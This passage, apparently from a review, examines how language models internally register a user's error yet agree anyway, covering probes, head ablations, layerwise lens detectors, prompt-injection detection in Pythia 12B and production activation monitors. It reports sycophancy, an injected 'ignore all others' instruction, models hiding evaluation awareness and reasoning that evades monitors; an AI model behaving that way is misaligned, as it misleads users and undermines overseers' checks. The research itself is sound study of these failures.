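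In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) studied the same behaviour in Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. The models gave free-form answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In Gemma, doubt changed answers in both directions, turning correct answers wrong on 21% of the questions and wrong answers correct on 11%.

Genadi and colleagues trained probes to distinguish sycophantic from steadfast replies, then pushed the model's vectors away from the sycophantic side. The table shows the accuracy of the second answer, given after the user's challenge:

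| Intervention | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6% | 37.2% |
| Push on attention heads | 53.6% | 49.3% |
| Push on MLPs | 39.6% | 39.8% |
| Push on the residual stream | 46.9% | 39.0% |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 48.1% | 48.2% |

The best MLP probe in Gemma was 97.3% accurate, yet steering the MLPs made the second answers slightly worse. A layer can therefore contain a clear sign of sycophancy without being a good place to change it. The attention heads where steering worked were in the middle layers and attended mainly to the user's doubt, which again suggests that the user's message acts before the last stage of the computation. In Llama, a plain instruction worked almost as well as steering the attention heads.

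### Heads that register an error

In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey's main evidence that models register the user's error comes from attention heads whose output depends on whether a claim is true. Pandey looked for these heads in twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two tasks. The first uses the "Am I correct?" prompts, with both right and wrong answers from the user. In the second, the model judges whether an isolated statement is true or false. For each task, Pandey ranked the heads by how much their average output differed between true and false claims.

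The two rankings largely agreed. In Gemma-2-2B, they shared 13 of their top 15 heads, compared with about one expected by chance. Across the twelve models, they shared between 40% and 87% of their top heads. The same heads therefore respond to a false claim whether or not it comes from a user who wants agreement.

Pandey then zeroed the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B. Agreement with wrong users rose from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging isolated statements went from 69% to 70%. These heads evidently help the model resist a wrong opinion, so they are not what overrides the truth. Surprisingly, the model judged isolated statements about as well without them, even though they carry a signal about truth in that task too. Perhaps other components can compensate for their loss there. Counting how often the altered model agrees with users who are right would help test whether the heads also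 affect a general readiness to say "yes".

The effect varies between models. In Qwen3-8B, which had agreed with every wrong user, zeroing the shared heads lowered agreement by 61 points. The model's accuracy on isolated statements was at chance level (50%) before and after, so the unchanged accuracy isn't evidence that its factual judgement survived. In Llama-3.1-70B, replacing the shared heads' outputs with averages changed agreement by 3.5 points, which Pandey could not distinguish from the effect of doing the same to random heads. Pandey attributes this to redundancy in large models. Removing a direction from the residual stream raised agreement by 10.5 points in that model and by 27 points in its successor, Llama-3.3-70B.

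Chen and colleagues object that these heads probably reflect truthfulness rather than the user's opinion. The objection follows from Pandey's comparison, in which both sets of prompts contain an opinion and only its truth differs. A head that registers "the user prefers B" would behave similarly in both sets, so the comparison would miss it. Chen and colleagues compare prompts with and without an opinion, which finds the heads that carry the opinion but not necessarily those that track whether it is true. Both studies can therefore be right about their own heads. Genadi and colleagues found limited overlap between their sycophancy directions and known truthfulness directions, which also suggests separate signals, although Pandey attributes that result to differences in prompt format.

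### An error signal without a lead

A model can carry a signal that the user is wrong even if the true answer never leads. Suppose the user's opinion makes the retrieval heads contribute −3 to the log-odds of the true answer on one question and −0.5 on another, while an error signal contributes +1 on both. If all the contributions build up evenly over the same layers, the log-odds fall steadily from 0 to −2 on the first question and rise steadily from 0 to +0.5 on the second. The model agrees with the user on the first question but not on the second, and neither curve reverses.

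Without the error signal, the final values would be −3 and −0.5, and the model would agree both times. Ablating the heads that carry the signal would thus double the rate of agreement, even though the true answer never led at one layer and then fell behind at a later one. Pandey's result in Gemma-2-2B could arise in the same way. It shows that the model has information against the user's claim, but not that the true answer was ahead at any layer.

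An error signal also does not necessarily identify the right answer. On a question with four options, evidence that B is wrong lowers B's score but does not distinguish between A, C and D, so a model could detect the user's mistake without retrieving the correct answer. This makes no difference on Pandey's prompts, because the truthful reply to "Am I correct?" is "no".

The signal can also persist when the model's behaviour changes. Llama-3.1-70B agreed with wrong users 39% of the time, while Llama-3.3-70B, which Meta retrained from the same base model, did so only 3.5% of the time. Yet the number of shared heads among the top 72 was similar, at 57 and 51. A monitor that detected only this signal would therefore not show whether the model was about to act on it.

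## From a layerwise pattern to a detector

In an experiment on late override, the researcher knows which answer is true, but a monitor that checks a model's answers in everyday use has to work without that information. It can detect only that the favoured answer changed from A to B partway through the layers. That change could be a late override, but it could equally be a correction, as when some of the models tested by Hu and colleagues favoured the wrong city before settling on the right one.

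### Why a reversal is weak evidence of an error

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, each with one true and one false option. On 10 of them, it switches from favouring the true answer to favouring the false one across its layers, and on 15 it switches the other way. A monitor that flags every reversal flags 25 answers, of which only 10 (40%) are false.

Suppose also that, of the remaining questions, the true answer led throughout on 55 and the false answer on 20. The model then gives 30 false answers in total, so a flag raises the probability of an error only from 30% to 40%. The monitor misses the 20 errors without a reversal, which include any cases of pre-emption. If the monitor replaced each flagged answer with the earlier favourite, accuracy would fall from 70% to 65%.

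The shape of the curve might help separate overrides from corrections. If 60% of overrides but only 20% of corrections had a long early lead, flagging only those reversals would give six correct alarms and three false ones, so 67% would be correct. For 90% of alarms to be correct, a long early lead would have to be 13.5 times as common among overrides as among corrections.

The proportions also depend on how often prompts are misleading. Suppose one prompt in 20 is misleading and the figures above apply to it, while on the other prompts 1% of answers go from true to false and 15% go from false to true. If a detector flagged every reversal, about 9% of its flags would be correct. A detector that performs well in an experiment where many prompts contain wrong opinions could therefore produce mostly false alarms in ordinary use.

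### Detecting prompt injections in Pythia 12B

Belrose and colleagues built an early detector from layerwise curves. They reasoned that if false demonstrations change how a prediction develops across the layers, other unusual inputs might too. They tested this with prompt injection, an attack that inserts text meant to replace a prompt's original instructions. They gave Pythia 12B nine tasks, with and without an added instruction to ignore all others and print a particular wrong answer.

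The detector used the tuned lens to record the log probability of each possible answer at every layer. The researchers trained two standard outlier-detection algorithms on normal examples of the resulting curves, with no injected prompts. They compared the results with a baseline that measures how unusual the full vector is at one middle layer.

Their measure of success was the AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen positive case (here, an injected prompt) a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect separation. The table shows five of the nine tasks, with one figure for each outlier algorithm:

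| Task | Accuracy, normal → injected | Tuned lens | Logit lens | One middle layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 67.1% → 0.0% | 0.99, 1.00 | 0.89, 0.61 | 1.00 |
| SST-2 | 82.9% → 49.1% | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.78, 0.61 | 1.00 |
| ARC-Easy | 72.8% → 31.7% | 0.59, 0.73 | 0.53, 0.59 | 0.73 |
| ARC-Challenge | 43.5% → 24.7% | 0.71, 0.81 | 0.73, 0.80 | 0.57 |
| SciQ | 95.5% → 62.6% | 0.62, 0.64 | 0.75, 0.70 | 0.75 |

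The tuned lens also scored between 0.98 and 1.00 on three other tasks. But the single-layer baseline did at least as well on every task except ARC-Challenge. On the ninth task, MC TACO, the baseline scored 1.00, compared with 0.74 at best for the tuned lens. The baseline uses thousands of numbers from one layer, while the curves use a few numbers from each of many layers. Belrose and colleagues suggest combining the two.

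This detector finds unusual inputs rather than cases where the model suppressed a true answer. On SST-2, the model still gave the correct sentiment for about half of the injected prompts, yet the detector separated injected prompts from normal ones almost perfectly, so it must have flagged many prompts that the model answered correctly. The test set also contained only normal and injected prompts, so the results do not show whether the detector would flag a harmless but unusual instruction.

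### Detectors that use the whole curve

More recent detectors learn from labelled examples which internal patterns accompany false answers. *TriLens* (2026) uses the logit lens to measure how uncertain the prediction is at each layer. Its measure is the entropy,

H = −Σ p(v) · ln p(v)

where p(v) is the probability of token v. Entropy is low when one token has most of the probability and high when many tokens share it. A small neural network then uses the entropies from all the layers to separate supported answers from hallucinated ones, meaning false or unsupported statements that the model presents as fact. It had the highest AUROC in 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, and it beat an earlier detector, ICR Probe, by an average of 12.1 points on a scale of 100.

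These results show that layerwise curves can help predict errors, but entropy does not show which answer is more likely. If two answers share all the probability, the entropy is 0.33 nats whether the true answer or the false one has 90%. Entropy is higher when the two are equally likely, but the model passes through that point both when later layers override a true answer and when they correct a false one.

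*HalluTracer* (2026) also discards the direction of a reversal. It trains a probe for truthfulness at each layer, applies the probes to the last position of the prompt, and averages their scores before the model writes anything. Scores of +3, +1 and −4 at successive layers average to zero, and so do the same scores in the opposite order. The average may still predict errors well, but it cannot distinguish a late override from a late correction.

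*LayerLens* (Rathi, 2026) has a more basic problem, because its score can be computed only when the correct next word is already known. The score measures how smoothly that word's rank rises through the layers, how early it enters the top 100 and how long it stays in the top 10. It predicted whether the model would be right with an AUROC of 0.815, compared with 0.778 for the model's final probability. But when the final probability was between 0.4 and 0.6, where a user would most want help, the score did worse than that probability, at 0.601 compared with 0.837, even with the correct word known. A usable version would have to follow the model's own favourite word instead, and its AUROC could be quite different.

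### Truth probes on unfamiliar questions

A truth probe could solve the problem if it recognised true answers to unlabelled questions. Such probes can be almost perfect on familiar data. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), probes on Llama-3.1-8B reached an AUROC of about 0.998 across layers 12 to 24 on the HaluEval-QA dataset. A score this high may partly reflect differences in wording between the true and hallucinated answers. On TruthfulQA, the AUROC rose, levelled off in the second half of the network and fell slightly near the output. This fall means the probes became slightly worse at ranking answers, not that the model's preference reversed.

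Probes trained on one kind of statement can fail on another. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple factual statements and tested them on negated versions. In layers 4 to 10, the AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, because the probes consistently rated true statements as false and false ones as true. In the middle layers, the probes rated negated statements correctly. A curve built from these probes would therefore show a false negated statement first as "true" and then as "false", even if the model's assessment never changed.

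*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes for different tasks mostly pointed in very different directions and transferred between tasks only when their directions were similar. The paper presents this as evidence against a universal representation of truth. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) dispute this inference in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, proposing that general and specialised truth directions exist side by side and that a probe trained on one kind of truth learns a mixture of them. If so, poor transfer shows only that the training data did not isolate the general direction.

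The main experiments used Llama-3.3-70B and statements about definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes scored above 0.95 on the kind of truth they were trained on and transferred well to the other four. But they scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic answers, which came from science and maths questions where the model changed its original answer after a user with a relevant qualification gave a different one. A single probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on each of them, including sycophancy, so a general direction exists.

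To explain the failures of transfer, Ying and colleagues compared the directions of pairs of probes. They used a version of cosine similarity that ignores directions in which the vectors barely vary:

similarity = wᵀΣv / √( wᵀΣw · vᵀΣv )

Here w and v are the two probes' weights, and Σ measures how the entries of the test vectors vary together. This similarity accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. But calculating it requires a probe trained on labels from the new domain, so it is more useful for explaining a failure than for predicting one.

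Assistant training seems to make the problem worse. Probes trained on factual, logical, fictional and definitional truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophancy in the base versions of two Llama models. In the assistant versions, their AUROC was 0.62 for the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.59 for the 8-billion one. Ying and colleagues conclude that assistant training moves sycophancy away from other kinds of falsehood in the model's representations.

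Another possible explanation is that the model treats the user's answer as correct. This could happen if a wrong opinion redirects the model before it retrieves an answer, as the patching experiments suggest. A truth probe would then correctly show no sign of a lie. The success of probes trained on sycophantic examples does not rule this out, because they may detect only that an opinion changed the answer, and not any judgement that the answer was false.

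### Probes trained to detect sycophancy

A probe trained directly on sycophantic replies does not need a general truth direction. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained such probes on Llama-3.1-8B. In their examples, a professor states a belief and the assistant either agrees with it or gives a different answer. Agreement counts as sycophantic only if the belief is false. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.976 on new examples of the same kinds and 0.879 on arithmetic, which was not in the training data.

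A probe could score nearly as well by detecting only agreement. Every sycophantic reply agrees with the user, but so did 29% of the non-sycophantic replies in the training data, because the user was right. A classifier that perfectly recognised only agreement would rank 71% of the pairs correctly and tie on the rest, for an AUROC of 0.71 + 0.29/2, or 0.855. If the arithmetic examples had a similar mix, 0.879 is hardly better. Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge not checking for this shortcut. They could check by testing the probe only on replies that agree with the user, some rightly and some wrongly.

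How well a probe transfers between kinds of sycophancy depends on the model as well as the task. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) trained separate probes for sycophancy about facts and about opinions, then tested each on the other kind. In Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC fell by 0.30 for the factual probe and 0.22 for the opinion probe. In Gemma-3-12B, it fell by only 0.07 and 0.06.

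A high AUROC does not guarantee a usable detector. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, trained a probe on prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer, then tested it without retraining. On reworded prompts and a new dataset, its AUROC still rounded to 1.00. When the user instead argued for the wrong answer or objected after the model had replied, the AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.82. Sycophantic replies still tended to score higher, but accuracy at the original threshold was only 50% to 52%. Nearly all the scores had probably shifted to one side of the threshold, so the detector would flag almost every reply or almost none. Resetting the threshold would require labelled examples of the new kind of pressure.

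*The Hypocrisy Gap* (2026) comes closer to testing for a suppressed truth. It trains a truth probe on neutral prompts and compares the probe's score with the reply the model gives under pressure. It also separately examines cases where the probe indicates that the model knows the user is wrong. This is a sensible way to exclude questions the model cannot answer, but if the probe is wrong, the analysis will misjudge what the model knows.

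### Asking the question again

A much simpler check is to remove the user's opinion or the false examples, ask the question again and compare the two answers. This requires no access to the model's internal vectors. It also catches cases of pre-emption, which a reversal detector misses by definition. For single-token answers, it takes one more run of the model. A lens or probe takes less compute because it can reuse vectors the model has already computed, but it is only worth using if that saving outweighs its extra errors.

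Many of the detectors already depend on this check. Ying and colleagues identified sycophantic answers by first asking each question without the user's biography or opinion. Shapira and colleagues also began with questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. A probe trained on such labels learns to predict the result of asking again. It may be faster than asking again, but we cannot use these labels to show that it is more accurate.

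A changed answer may be true, because users are sometimes right. Suppose that a model answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly on its own, and adopts the user's answer in half of the cases where the two disagree. If users are right 60% of the time, regardless of whether the model is right, then out of 1,000 questions the model changes 160 answers from true to false and 60 from false to true, so 73% of the changed answers are false. If users are right 90% of the time, the numbers are 40 and 90, and 31% of the changed answers are false. The comparison shows that the prompt changed the answer, but not which answer to trust.

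Shapira and colleagues argue that sycophancy is part of a general, often useful tendency to revise answers in response to new information. In their tests, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's position 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. When the same suggestions, half of which were correct, came from a source described as reliable, the rates were 27% and 98%. A monitor that treated every changed answer as an error would rate Opus 5 far above Sonnet 5, even though Opus 5 also resisted many corrections from reliable sources.

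The two behaviours seem to depend partly on the same weights. Setting 1,000 weights involved in sycophancy to zero in each of two smaller models also made the models less willing to accept correct answers from reliable sources. A system that automatically restored the neutral answer would do similar damage, because it would discard useful information along with misleading opinions.

Asking again is also harder outside an experiment. The user's opinion may be only implied, or may come with facts that the model needs. Worked examples may be all that defines the task. As Simhi and colleagues found, even a harmless change of wording can alter the answer. Asking several neutral versions of the question would reduce false alarms from this source, but would require more runs.

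Anthropic uses a different kind of second question on real conversations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adds a short instruction after each reply, asking Claude to assess the safety of the conversation. This adds little computation because the system reuses its stored computation for the conversation so far. On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

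Even a 1% false-positive rate can make most flags wrong if harmful conversations are rare. If one in 1,000 were harmful, about 7% of the flags would be correct. The method is also designed to detect misuse rather than false answers, and it leaves the original conversation in the prompt. A model asked to check its facts with that conversation still present could be misled again by the user's opinion, so a test for sycophancy has to remove the opinion first.

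### Information, disposition and belief

If the true answer leads at a middle layer, a researcher might say that the model had information about the truth, that it was disposed to give the true answer, or that it believed the true answer. Each claim needs more evidence than the one before.

The claim that the layer contained information about the truth applies to many questions taken together. If the leading answer at layer 16 is right on 80% of questions with four options, the vectors at that layer carry this information. A lead on one question cannot show this, since it may come from lens bias. The claim is also easy to satisfy. Fedzechkina and colleagues recovered nearly every property they tested from their models' residual streams, including the colours of background objects that the question did not mention, which makes finding the truth there less surprising.

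The logit lens provides some support for the second claim. Researchers can test a disposition more directly by changing the model, as Halawi and colleagues did when they removed GPT-J's late attention heads. A glass packed in foam is still fragile, and the model may likewise be disposed to give the true answer even though its late layers prevent it from doing so.

The late layers are part of the model, so the whole network, given the actual prompt, is disposed to give the false answer. Almost any internal vector would produce some answer if the remaining layers added nothing. A claim that the model favoured the true answer therefore has to name the change that would bring that answer out. For example, "with these five heads removed, the model answers correctly" describes a disposition that can be tested, unlike "the model really wanted to say A".

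*On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025) treats the tuned lens's output as an indication of what the model "believes" after each layer. This is convenient shorthand, but people normally expect a belief to last and to affect what someone says and does in various situations. A lead that disappears after six layers and doesn't affect the answer has few of these features. Pandey is more careful in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, which uses "lying" for an internal signal that distinguishes true from false statements and doesn't claim that the model knows or intends anything.

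The case for belief would be stronger if the model gave the true answer under many neutral wordings and used it in related questions, and if changing the internal representation of that answer changed both behaviours. Experiments on truth directions give mixed results on the last point. When Ying and colleagues pushed a model's vectors along directions specific to one kind of truth, the model became more confident in correct answers, but pushing along the general truth direction made its performance slightly worse. The model may therefore not rely on the general direction, even though that direction is the best candidate for representing truth.

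Even if a model believes the true answer under a neutral prompt, a user's opinion might change that belief rather than cause the model to hide it. Shapira and colleagues tested this by telling four frontier models either that the user would see their answer or that only an independent grader would. In both cases, they told the models that the score depended only on accuracy. The user's wrong claim shifted the answers by about the same amount either way. If the models had kept their original belief and agreed only to please the user, they should have agreed less when the user could not see the answer. The result fits a change of belief better, although training could also have produced a habit of agreeing with the user whoever sees the answer.

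### Monitors that read activations in production

Companies have begun to monitor deployed models' internal vectors, mainly to look for dangerous or dishonest behaviour. Lindsey (2026) explains Anthropic's reasons in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so their written reasoning may reveal less. For example, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

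Anthropic now runs production monitors that build on tools for translating a model's internal activity into text. Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool. One language model describes an internal vector in words, and another tries to reconstruct the vector from that description. Both are trained to bring the reconstruction close to the original. In pre-release tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool's descriptions indicated that the model believed it was being evaluated, even though it had not said so. The researchers supported these findings with other methods.

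The researchers have more evidence for saying "believed" than the true answer's lead at one layer, because they checked the claim in several ways. But the training rewards a description only for helping to rebuild the vector, not directly for being faithful. A description that mentions the true answer would therefore raise the same questions as a lens that ranks it first. A monitor would still need to establish whether the answer is true, whether the description is accurate, and whether the model was about to use the answer or had only represented it along with everything else in the prompt.
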